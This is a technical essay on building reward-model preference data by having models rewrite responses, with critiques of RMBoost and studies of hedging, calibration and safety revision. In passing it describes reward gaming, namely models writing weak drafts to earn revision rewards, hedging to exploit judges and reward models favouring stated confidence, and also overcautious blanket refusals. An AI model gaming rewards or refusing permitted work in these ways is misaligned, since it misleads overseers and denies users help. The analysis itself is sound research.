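Shen and colleagues remove both label terms from the formula for β, so they don't calculate β for failed edits. They reason that a developer can swap the two responses in a pair along with the label, which makes "the first response is better" and "the second response is better" occur equally often. They therefore treat $\Pr(l)$ and $\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ as uniform and cancel them. This leaves only the density ratio, so β is close to 1 whenever edited responses resemble ordinary ones.

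Swapping the order of the responses balances the label prior but doesn't change the true label probability, which is specific to each pair of responses. Suppose an editor is told to make the original Suez Canal answer less relevant, and adds the exact day of the opening as a supposedly useless detail. Only 5% of readers would prefer the original, which the program has marked as better. After a swap, the original comes second and the label marks the second response as better. Still only 5% of readers would agree with the label, and β is 12 in both orders.

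The cancellation requires all edits to succeed about equally well. The true label probability would then be around 0.95 for every pair, and the label terms would always equal about 0.5/0.95. Dropping them would be harmless, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change which reward model has the lowest loss. If the true label probability were instead one half for every pair, people would be evenly split on all of them and the labels would be worthless.

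The derivation includes a term for the judge's mistakes, $Q$, but none for the editor's. It therefore assumes that edits succeed and can't be used as evidence that they do. It is still useful for describing the effect of distribution shift when the labels are right. Whether rewriting produces less label noise than judging depends on how often edits fail.

### One pair in four

RMBoost's optional filter keeps a pair only if an AI judge's order matches the label, so the share of pairs it removes gives some indication of the failure rate. Shen and colleagues report that it removed about 25% of RMBoost pairs and less than 5% of RLCD pairs.

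They suggest that RLCD had fewer rejections because it changes only one aspect at a time, but their comparison used RLCD prompts that list all the aspects. A likelier reason is that RLCD's bad responses are more obviously bad. One of its prompts asks for a response "that a good LLM will not generate", while an editor who starts with a good response can leave most of its qualities in place.

A rejection could mean that the edit failed or that the judge made a mistake. If $f$ is the share of failed edits and $e$ is the judge's error rate, and the two are independent, the rate of disagreement is

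$$d = f(1 - e) + (1 - f)e$$

With $d$ at 25%, the share of failed edits depends heavily on how good the judge is:

| Judge's error rate | Failed edits | Share of rejected pairs with a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 16% |
| 20% | 8% | 73% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% |

The low RLCD figure suggests an error rate of at most about 5% on obvious contrasts. Edited pairs are probably harder to judge, and the judge had to consider the whole guideline at once, which is where Shen and colleagues expect errors. An error rate nearer 20% is therefore more plausible, and most of the rejected pairs would then have been good. Some rejections may also have been ties, because the judge could answer that the two responses were the same, which wouldn't match the label either. People would have to read a sample of the rejected pairs to find out, and Shen and colleagues report no such check.

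Skipping the filter made little difference to accuracy. For a reward model built on Gemini-Nano-1, it fell from 67.97% to 67.41% on QA Feedback and from 90.23% to 89.06% on Ultra Feedback, and stayed at 77.34% on TLDR. These differences may be due to chance. All but one of the twelve accuracies in this set of experiments are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that Shen and colleagues scored 256 test pairs per dataset. If so, the drop on Ultra Feedback amounts to three pairs.

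This is what one would expect if most of the rejected pairs were good, because the filter would have thrown away useful data along with the errors. Failed edits also made up a smaller share of the training data because at least half of the pairs had human labels.

Reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random error, too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the training labels with random ones lowered the RewardBench score from 0.843 to 0.804, and replacing 50% lowered it to 0.757. About half of the random labels would still have been correct, so replacing 40% of the labels is roughly equivalent to using a judge that is wrong 20% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of them mislabelled. The scaling trend under study persisted with a slightly looser fit, though the researchers suspect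 that noisy labels require more comparisons.

This tolerance also weakens the case for RMBoost, because avoiding random errors is a less convincing explanation for any improvement if those errors do little damage. Random errors mainly make a reward model less confident. For a pair on which 95% of people agree, the best-fitting difference in score is 2.9 with human labels and 1.2 with labels from a judge that is wrong 20% of the time, but the better response scores higher in both cases. Systematic errors are more serious. They can lead the reward model to score the worse response higher, for example when a judge favours a confident tone or when an editor's failed upgrades all add the same kind of padding.

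### Responses that need no improvement

Upgrades are especially prone to this kind of error. RMBoost can request a better version without checking whether the response has room for improvement. The upgraded Suez Canal answer already has exact dates and needs little else. An editor told to improve it again might add a sentence about the canal's importance to trade, and readers might be evenly split on whether that helped. The program would still mark the longer version as better every time. Degradations rarely have this problem, because almost any good answer can be made worse.

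An editor could instead choose to leave the response alone. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to make this choice while following a list of principles supplied by the user or developer. The model writes a draft, assesses it against the principles and outputs KEEP or REVISE. It keeps a draft that is adequate or has only minor faults. Otherwise it writes a critique and a revised response. In two examples, the model keeps a balanced answer about choosing a phone and revises a refusal to help promote separatism because the refusal offered no lawful alternatives, such as community forums.

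Training has two phases. The model first learns the format from examples in which GPT-4.1 made the decisions and wrote the critiques and revisions. Two thirds of these examples are revisions. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, an AI judge compares each revision with the draft. The model gets 1 point if the revision wins, 0 for a tie or a KEEP decision, and −0.3 if the revision loses.

On its own, this reward would encourage the model to write a bad draft and then fix it. The judge therefore also compares the draft with a response from the original, untrained model, for 1, 0 or −1 points. If both the draft and the revision win their comparisons, the model receives 2 more points. A deliberately bad draft followed by a successful revision earns −1 + 1 = 0 points. An honest draft that ties with the original model's response, followed by a successful revision, earns 1 point, and two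 wins earn 4. (The model also earns points for correct format and for ranking well against its other attempts at the same prompt, and loses some for excessive length.)

RMBoost has no such safeguard, and it may upgrade a response that was deliberately made poor. The label is likely to be correct, but the reward model then learns to tell good responses from deliberately bad ones, which may be rare in actual use.

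The safeguard in Reflect-Reasoning protects the draft but does little to discourage unnecessary revision. A revision gains 1 point if it beats the draft and loses only 0.3 if the draft wins, so revising raises the expected score from this comparison whenever the revision wins more than 23% of the comparisons that aren't ties. For Mistral-7B, Bell and colleagues removed the penalty. After training, the four models for which they report rates revised between 91.2% and 100% of their drafts. Qwen-3.8-27B revised only 21% when prompted to follow the same procedure without training, and 100% after training. Many of the test prompts were designed to cause conflicts with the principles, which would justify frequent revision, but the trained models rarely chose the KEEP option.

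The extra revising didn't obviously make the responses worse. When a trained model and its prompted counterpart had both revised, the judge preferred the trained model's response 55.0% to 82.9% of the time, depending on the model. But the trained models' final responses were about twice as long on average. When the trained model's response was no longer than its counterpart's, Olmo-3-7B won only 45.2% of comparisons, while Mistral-7B and Tulu-3-8B still won about three quarters.

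For preference data, a KEEP decision could prevent some false upgrades, because the program would request only a worse version of any response the model marked KEEP. But the instruction would have to make KEEP a real option, and using a judge to check whether each revision beat its original would bring back the errors that fixing the label was meant to avoid. Bell and colleagues train the model that writes the responses, and do not train a reward model on its drafts and revisions.

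## What helpfulness and honesty guidelines do to the edit

When a program prompts a model to improve a response, the guideline defines what counts as "better". The model can often meet that definition by changing a few words. If those changes don't improve the answer, training on the resulting preference pair rewards superficial edits.

RMBoost's guideline for general prompts lists five aspects: honesty, truthfulness, faithfulness to the input, helpfulness and verbalized calibration, which means stating confidence as a number. Shen and colleagues took four of the definitions almost word for word from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the source of their Ultra Feedback data. Cui and colleagues had used the definitions to vary the behavior of the 17 models that answered their prompts. They drew one principle for each response and put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions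 that a model reads before the user's message, so no response had to satisfy all the principles at once. RMBoost applies the aspects jointly, so a response without a confidence percentage counts as defective.

Argilla's *principles* lists the full set in code, including eleven versions of the honesty principle. One version calls for phrases such as "I think" only when the assistant isn't certain. That wording is harder to misread than RMBoost's version.

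### The cheapest edit for each definition

Under the definition of honesty, the assistant should state its uncertainty explicitly, be confident on questions it knows well and modest on unfamiliar ones, and use "weakeners" such as "I guess" and "perhaps". Only the weakeners are words an editor can copy, so the easiest edit is to insert them. The Suez Canal answer would become, "I guess the Suez Canal opened in November 1869, perhaps after about ten years of construction." But a model that can edit this answer almost certainly knows the year. Presenting a well-documented date as a guess makes the answer less honest about what the model knows, yet the program still marks the rewrite as better.

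The same edit would be right if the model could only guess at the answer. Likewise, deleting "perhaps" makes a response worse if the doubt was justified and better if it wasn't. The correct label for an honesty edit therefore depends on how reliably the model can answer the question, which can't be determined from either response.

Verbalized calibration requires a percentage at the end of the response, and an editor can add "Confidence: 95%" to any response. Calibration is a property of many answers, since about 95% of the answers a model gives with 95% confidence should be correct. Nobody can tell from one response whether its number is calibrated, and RMBoost has no step that measures this. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) has a better source for the number, which is the share of correct answers when the model is sampled several times on the same question. The method writes that share into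 the training response, so a model with an expected accuracy of 0.9 learns to write that it is about 90% confident. This works only for questions with a known answer.

The definition of helpfulness combines accurate, relevant and up-to-date information with content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". Adding accurate information takes knowledge, but a rewriter can make a sentence sound more engaging just by adding an adjective and an exclamation mark, as in "The fascinating Suez Canal opened in November 1869!" Positivity can also conflict with accuracy, for instance if the user asks how many labourers died building the canal. AI judges may not penalise the livelier version. In Cao and colleagues' data, the more enthusiastic response was preferred 63.0% of the time and the friendlier one 64.3%. These are only correlations, and better answers may also have been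 friendlier.

Truthfulness requires the assistant to stick to the facts and invent nothing. The easiest way to degrade the response is to change a digit of the year, which alters the substance. Upgrading it is harder because the original is already true. The assistant can lower the risk of error by being vague: "The Suez Canal opened in the later nineteenth century, after years of construction." This version is true and contains no weakeners, but the reader learns less from it. A reward model might not penalise the loss. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's preferences with those of four reward models and a set of AI judges, and finds that both groups favoured vague statements more than people did.

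The remaining definition requires "the article" to be faithful to "the original press release". General prompts contain no press release, and Argilla's listing has no such principle, so the definition probably comes from a guideline for another task. An editor could ignore the definition, or it could treat the user's prompt as the press release and delete whatever the prompt doesn't support. The question about the Suez Canal contains neither the date nor the duration, so the editor would then delete almost all of the answer.

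The wording permits all these edits, but Shen and colleagues don't report how often their editor made them. A strong model may well have applied the definitions sensibly most of the time.

### Truthfulness, honesty and hedging

A response is truthful if its claims are correct. It is honest if the confidence it expresses matches what the model knows. Hedging is the use of words such as "perhaps" and "I guess". *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) observes that researchers often conflate honesty with truthfulness, and that training for honesty can simply lead models to add "unsure" language. Suitable edits can change one property without the others:

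| Situation | Edit | Truthfulness | Honesty | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the year | Adds "Confidence: 40%" to the correct answer | Same | Worse | Same |
| The model doesn't know the year | "I'm not sure, perhaps 1869" becomes "I'm not sure, perhaps 1871" | Worse | Same | Same |
| The model knows the year, and the user has it wrong | "You have the wrong year. It was 1869" becomes "You might have the wrong year. It was 1869" | Same | Same | More |

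The last edit concerns politeness. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, or to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. Counting hedging words is therefore a poor way to measure expressed confidence.

People also disagree about what counts as hedging. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two of the researchers gave answers separate scores for correctness and verbal uncertainty. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.853 on correctness but only 0.498 on verbal uncertainty. After rereading their definitions and rescoring verbal uncertainty, they agreed completely. They had the definitions from the start, so careful reading seems to matter as much as careful wording, but an editing model reads its guideline only once per pair.

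UltraFeedback contains a second account of honesty, the one that GPT-4 used to rate the finished responses. *Tulu 3* (2024) adapted this rubric, *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) prints a copy, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* still used a version of it in 2026. Its scale runs from 1 to 5:

- A confident answer that is entirely wrong scores 1.
- An unconfident answer that is entirely wrong scores 2.
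- "I don't know" scores 3.
- A correct but unconfident answer scores 4.
- A correct and confident answer scores 5.

UltraFeedback's rubric counts an answer as confident if it expresses no uncertainty, so the Suez Canal answer would score 5 as written and 4 with "I guess" in front. The score would drop even though the edit satisfies UltraFeedback's own definition of honesty. A weakness of the rubric itself is that a model that guesses correctly with full confidence scores higher than one that admits it was guessing.

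*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* objects that expressing uncertainty appropriately would require introspection, which language models by themselves lack, so "I'm not sure" reflects only what text is likely in that context. The sampling in *Alignment for Honesty* partly answers this objection, because it measures what a model gets right without relying on introspection. Preference pairs are also difficult to judge for honesty because honesty depends on the speaker. The reward model might later score a much smaller model that knows less than the editor. "I'm not sure" could be honest from the small model but dishonest from the editor, and the reward model is given the same words in both cases.

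### What the definitions contributed

The loss of accuracy from replacing the definitions with general words varied by dataset. Shen and colleagues measured it with the Gemini-Nano-1 reward model, trained on a mixture of the original preference data and the rewritten pairs. The figures are percentages of test pairs ranked correctly:

| Dataset | Original data only | Rewrites without definitions added | Rewrites with definitions added |
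|---|---|---|---|
| QA Feedback | 63.67 | 63.67 | 67.97 |
| Ultra Feedback | 79.69 | 88.28 | 90.23 |
| TLDR | 74.61 | 75.78 | 77.34 |

The definitions made the most difference on QA Feedback, where rewrites without them brought no gain, but the QA Feedback guideline has no honesty or helpfulness aspect. On Ultra Feedback, where those aspects apply, rewrites without definitions still gained 8.59 points, compared with 10.54 with them. If each test used 256 pairs, as seems likely from the figures, removing the definitions lowered the score by 11 pairs on QA Feedback, five on Ultra Feedback and four on TLDR. The two smaller drops could easily be due to chance.

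The experiment also removed all the definitions together, so the honesty definition might have helped, made no difference, or done some harm that the truthfulness definition outweighed.

In a separate analysis of the improvement on UltraFeedback by aspect, the honesty rating rose the most, by 1.67, and verbalized calibration the least, by 0.12. Shen and colleagues argue that poor data would have lowered the rating on at least one aspect. They describe the ratings as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, and the four aspects it rated were instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The source of the verbalized calibration figure is therefore unclear.

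Even a reliable gain of 1.67 in honesty would be hard to interpret. Under the five-point rubric, replacing a confident wrong answer with an equally confident correct one raises the honesty score from 1 to 5. A reward model that had become better at recognising correct answers could therefore appear to have learned about honesty.

### How reward models and judges score hedged answers

A reward model trained on edits that add "I guess" as an improvement would probably start out preferring responses without it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open OpenAssistant reward model on answers to questions about capital cities, varying openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed uncertainty scored −1.86. The model's preference training data showed a much milder version of the same pattern,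 with expressions of uncertainty in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones.

Some dislike of hedging is reasonable, because hedges can make extra work for the reader. Someone who reads "I guess" before the correct opening date of the Suez Canal, for example, will probably look it up. In the same study, people decided whether to rely on an assistant's answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. In another experiment, the assistant hedged five correct answers among the first 20 questions. Participants averaged 66% in those misleading rounds and 98% in the later ones, where the assistant hedged only wrong answers.

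Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank such answers. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one and $U$ is an added expression of uncertainty, then

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer slightly or not at all, and should raise the score of an incorrect one. Researchers tested five reward models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

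The bias turned out to be fairly easy to reduce without retraining. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal activations (the numbers from which it computes its score) for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that corresponds to hedging. They then removed that component from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of any new response before scoring it:

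$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After the correction, each reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could rank the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't. This pattern is closer to honesty than a general preference for hedging would be, although it still reflects the reward model's own knowledge. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

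AI judges show a similar but less uniform bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) finds that most judges mark down answers that express certainty or uncertainty, and penalize uncertainty more. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 70B assessed job interviews with identical technical content. It credited 7 of 11 confident candidates with at least a basic understanding, but only 2 of 11 of those who hedged. The bias also depends on the judging procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how far this shifted the verdicts. The probability of the outcome moved by at most 0.02 under the most resistant of three procedures, and by 0.08 to 0.14 under the least resistant.

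In Cao and colleagues' results, the more assertive response was preferred 64.9% of the time and the more qualified response 64.6% of the time, so judges don't simply punish doubt. The figure for acknowledging limitations was 58.5%. A qualification can add information, as in "1869, though work on the canal continued afterwards", while "I guess" adds none. RMBoost's optional filter might therefore catch some empty hedges. But its judge is given the same honesty definition as the editor, including the weakeners, and might approve them for that reason.

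### Training on expressions of uncertainty

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied numerical confidence, which the verbalized calibration aspect calls for. They appended random confidence scores to the responses in RewardBench, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the response was bad.

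Their remedy was to train existing reward models further on pairs that differ only in the number. If $y_c$ is the chosen response from an ordinary preference pair and $y_r$ is the rejected one, the reward model learns that

$$r(y_c, \text{high}) > r(y_c, \text{low}), \qquad r(y_r, \text{low}) > r(y_r, \text{high})$$

Much like conditioned rewrites, these pairs are very small edits with labels fixed in advance. Unlike in an RMBoost upgrade, the preferred direction depends on the quality of the answer. High confidence is better on a good response and worse on a bad one, so the reward model can't fit the data by always rewarding or always penalizing large numbers.

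Leng and colleagues then used the reward models in reinforcement learning. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, for which lower is better. For Llama 3 8B answering directly, the results on three question sets were:

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 |
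| Requests for confidence added, original reward model | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 |
| Requests for confidence added, corrected reward model | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 |

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number during training worsened calibration while the reward model still favoured high numbers, but improved it once the reward model had learned from the corrected pairs. Accuracy changed little. The improvement may come partly from generally lower confidence, because the model did not consistently get better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. On a measure of that ability, where 0.5 is chance, the corrected version scored 0.61 on SciQ against 0.65 for ordinary training, but 0.58 against 0.54 on TruthfulQA. The preference labels are also only a proxy for correctness. A response may be rejected for rudeness even though it is accurate, and training would then wrongly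 favour low confidence in it.

Several newer methods do without preference pairs and score stated confidence directly against the right answer. They use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

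The expected Brier penalty is lowest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a model that chooses among a fixed set of confidence values. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness in reinforcement learning, and reports much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence stated during the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer.

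Training can therefore improve calibration if the reward depends on whether the answer was right. These results don't show that pairs made under a general instruction to be honest have the same effect. Rewarding hedges without checking them can also make a model hedge too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, penalizes excess hedges because a model could exploit its judge by hedging systematically. The number of hedges allowed without penalty increases with caption length. Each hedge above that number multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges reduce it by about 39%.

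Where a response expresses uncertainty also matters. The instructions for human annotators in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describe natural uncertainty as woven into the response, rather than added at the beginning or end. RMBoost's percentage has to come at the end, and an inserted "I guess" will often come at the beginning.

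A rewriting program could apply the two-way design of Leng and colleagues to hedging words as well as numbers. It would mark "I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1879" as better than the same wrong answer without the hedge, and a plain "1869" as better than a hedged "1869". The program would need the correct year to set either label, but RMBoost's prompts for Ultra Feedback include no reference answer.

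## What safety guidelines do to the edit

The guidelines Shen and colleagues wrote for RMBoost don't include a safety aspect, so their results don't show what a model does when asked to make an answer safer. That evidence comes mainly from studies of critique and revision, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. Most of these studies examine the revised answers, or assistants trained on them, rather than reward models trained on pairs of originals and revisions. They still matter for preference data, because labeling every revision as better produces a wrong label whenever the revision is no safer.

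### Instructions for the reviser

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, tell the reviser to address a critique "while refusing unsafe requests" and to keep the answer short and clear. A brief refusal is the easiest way to comply. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ask for a polite refusal that explains why the model can't answer. In their critique prompt, they recommend refusing only "if necessary". They found by trial and error that this wording, along with a list of kinds of harm to look for, kept the model from rewriting harmless answers.

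In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) require the reviser to be kind and educational, and to steer the conversation towards something useful to the user. They stress empathy because early revisions, which cited articles of law, sometimes came across as strict and almost rude.

The principles behind the critique also matter. *Beyond Preferences* used one revision template with two constitutions (lists of principles) of ten items each. One constitution included a principle against false or harmful information and a principle about ethical standards, while the other covered only clarity, detail, relevance and style. For each constitution, the researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B on the revisions and then, using DPO, on pairs that a judge had labelled under the same principles. On 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the version trained without a safety principle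 made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the version trained with safety principles.

Both versions had learned from revisions written under the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests. But the template allows the reviser to use only the critique, and each critique applies one principle drawn at random. A critique of an answer's paragraph structure gives the reviser no reason to remove anything dangerous. Even in the safer constitution, only about two of the ten principles concern harm or ethics, so most critiques applied a principle about something else. (The judge's labels may also explain part of the difference.) Bell and colleagues avoid this problem in Reflect-Reasoning by giving the model 8 to 15 principles at once.

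### Three edits of one answer

Suppose a user wants to send a birthday card to a former colleague but doesn't have her address. The request is probably innocent, though a stalker could make the same one. A model replies, "Ask a mutual friend to pass it on, or follow her home from work to see where she lives." Here are three rewrites meant to make this answer safer.

| Edit | New version | Safety | Helpfulness |
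|---|---|---|---|
| Added warning | Ask a mutual friend to pass it on, or follow her home from work to see where she lives. Please respect her privacy. | Same | Same |
| Blanket refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | Better | Worse |
| Selective removal | Ask a mutual friend to pass it on. I'd advise against tracking down her address yourself, because that could frighten her. | Better | About the same |

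The added warning is a shallow rewrite, one that changes the answer's surface but not its substance. The user still learns to follow the colleague home. A scoring guide in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) gives detailed harmful instructions at most 0.10 out of 1, and answers with some harmful details and disclaimers 0.10 to 0.20. A clear refusal of a harmful request, with safe alternatives, receives at least 0.95.

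The blanket refusal removes the dangerous advice, so it isn't shallow in this sense. But it also removes the good advice, and the same sentence would fit any request. A reward model could rank the pair correctly by detecting "I'm sorry", without learning what was wrong with the original.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show how much damage that phrase can do. They took 256 safe answers to harmful requests and had a language model split each into a stock refusal and a rationale, the explanation of why the request is harmful. They then trained base models on different versions of these answers, along with 1,024 ordinary examples. The results for Llama 3.1 8B include a test of harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon:

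| Safety answers in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Deleting the stock refusal made the model much more likely to answer harmless questions but slightly less safe. On a second set of harmful requests, though, the rationale alone did as well as the full answer. The best results came from rationales that named the action, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal". These results come from supervised training, so the effect on a reward model could differ, but a reward model can learn the same cue.

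Of the three edits, only selective removal shows a reward model which part of the answer was harmful, because the useful advice appears in both responses and so can't explain the preference. Selective removal is also the hardest edit to make, since the editor has to find the harmful part first.

### Whether revision removes the harm

Small models often fail to find the harm in a response. Chacón Menke and Tan tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first altered the models' internal activations to suppress refusals, so that any improvement would come from the critique and revision. They used 90 requests from HarmBench, a collection of prompts for harmful content, with 15 from each of six categories.

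Revision reduced harm most in the two models based on Llama. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before answering, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B improved much less. Their critiques often missed the harm, and some suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 8B failed, it tended to identify the problem but add a warning and keep the harmful content, as in the shallow edit above.

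Suppressing refusals had damaged some models more than others, which complicates the comparison. On a test of everyday moral judgments, Qwen fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama 3.1 lost less than a point. Yet Qwen still scored between 67% and 88% on the multiple-choice safety tests. It could often recognise harm when given a list of options, but not when writing a critique. A rewriting program that prompts a model for a "safer" version relies on the model to recognise harm without such a list. The program could instead prompt for a less safe version of a good answer, though this requires a model that will write harmful text.

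*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B. The first stage used 10,000 revised conversations. The second used DPO instead of a reward model, with 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had chosen the less harmful answer. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HEx-PHI test fell from 71% to 42%. The MT-Bench score, which the paper used to rate ordinary conversation, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46.

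Zhang attributes the lower MT-Bench score to refusals, but the benchmark consists of ordinary questions, and most of the loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. Another likely cause is what Zhang calls model collapse, in which the assistant ended some answers by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. In preference data, those emojis would be an edit trace, a regularity that shows which response the model edited, and a reward model might learn to reward them.

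### Legal articles in place of general principles

Delage and colleagues tested whether existing laws could replace principles written for the purpose. Their program sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. It then gives the model the matching articles of the French Penal Code. The model critiques its original answer against those articles and revises it once. For comparison, they ran four rounds of critique and revision under the general principles of Constitutional AI.

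They used 1,000 adversarial prompts, which are harder to recognise as harmful than direct requests. With GPT-5 as the judge, these are the shares of answers that were harmful:

| Model | Original | Revised under general principles | Revised under legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

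A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm overall but ranked the two methods the same way. The legal version also took less than half the time, because it needed only one round.

It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from the law itself. The legal version selects articles that fit the prompt, while Constitutional AI picks principles at random. The legal version's revision prompt is also stricter, and forbids harmful content "even in a fictional or creative context". Delage and colleagues leave open whether the theme's name would be enough without the articles' text, although their early evidence suggests that the text helps, particularly with weaker models. The test also left out prompts that didn't fit any theme, about 20% of the source dataset, although general principles can be applied to them.

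The study also provides little evidence of how much usefulness the revisions lost. Judges scored each method 1 or 0 on each prompt, mainly for reducing harm, but they were supposed to give 0 to a revision that was safe but purely evasive. In all twelve combinations of model, method and judge, the share of revisions that scored 1 and the share that were still harmful add up to exactly 100%, so the score seems to have measured only harm.

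### Which principles match human choices

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared 185 principles before training any model on them. For each principle, Llama 3 8B chose between two responses in 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched those people had made 57.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

Principles with positive wording ("most reliable") matched human choices more often than those with negative wording ("least unreliable"). The odds of agreement were 1.27 times as high, which would raise an agreement rate of 55% to about 61%. Principles that describe an action agreed with human choices slightly more often than those that describe a trait, and principles about ethics and rights agreed more often than those about neutrality and caution.

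Training produced nearly the opposite pattern. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on choices made under Anthropic's principles, and a judge compared its responses with the original model's. The trained model won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 24.7% on putting humanity first. There were exceptions to the pattern, including the lowest win rate, which was on a negative principle about ethical sensitivity.

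C3AI tests how principles affect choosing between responses, not rewriting them, and the two tasks may call for different wording. A judge can use the principle "discourages harmful activity" to compare two finished answers, but an editor can satisfy it by adding a sentence of discouragement to a dangerous answer. "Remove any advice on following people" is negative and narrow, but an editor can't satisfy it by adding a warning. Nobody seems to have tested this difference directly.

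### When helpfulness and safety conflict

Under a guideline that lists both helpfulness and safety, the blanket refusal in the birthday-card example is safer than the original but less helpful. An RMBoost pair has only one label, so a program that asked for an upgrade labels the refusal as better. If the program asked for a degradation instead, the editor could make the answer less complete by deleting the advice to follow the colleague home, and the program would then label the dangerous original as better.

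In one of Zhang's examples, a user asked which bank robbers had been most successful at getting away with it. The original answer began a list of historical robbers with John Dillinger, and the revision replaced the history with remarks about the severity of crime. When later labeling two new answers to the question, GPT-4o preferred one that declined because the topic would take too much research over one that said bank robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o's instructions mentioned only toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, so the refusal wasn't penalized for its implausible excuse.

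One solution is to set an order of priority. The judge prompt in *LifeAlign* (2025) sets a strict one, in which refusal is the only acceptable response to an unsafe prompt. If the judge classed the birthday-card request as unsafe, even the selective removal would fail. *QA-LIGN* (2025) scores helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately, but caps the total if the answer violates safety, however good the rest is.

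Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a more gradual rule that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. One reward model scores helpfulness, $h$, and another scores safety, $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose the original birthday-card answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the refusal 0.2 and 1, and the selective removal 0.8 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, so the refusal ranks above the original but well below the selective removal. A safer answer doesn't always get a higher reward, though. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety receives 0.45, more than the refusal. Whether that is acceptable depends on which answers get a safety score of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues reserve such scores for borderline violations of low severity.

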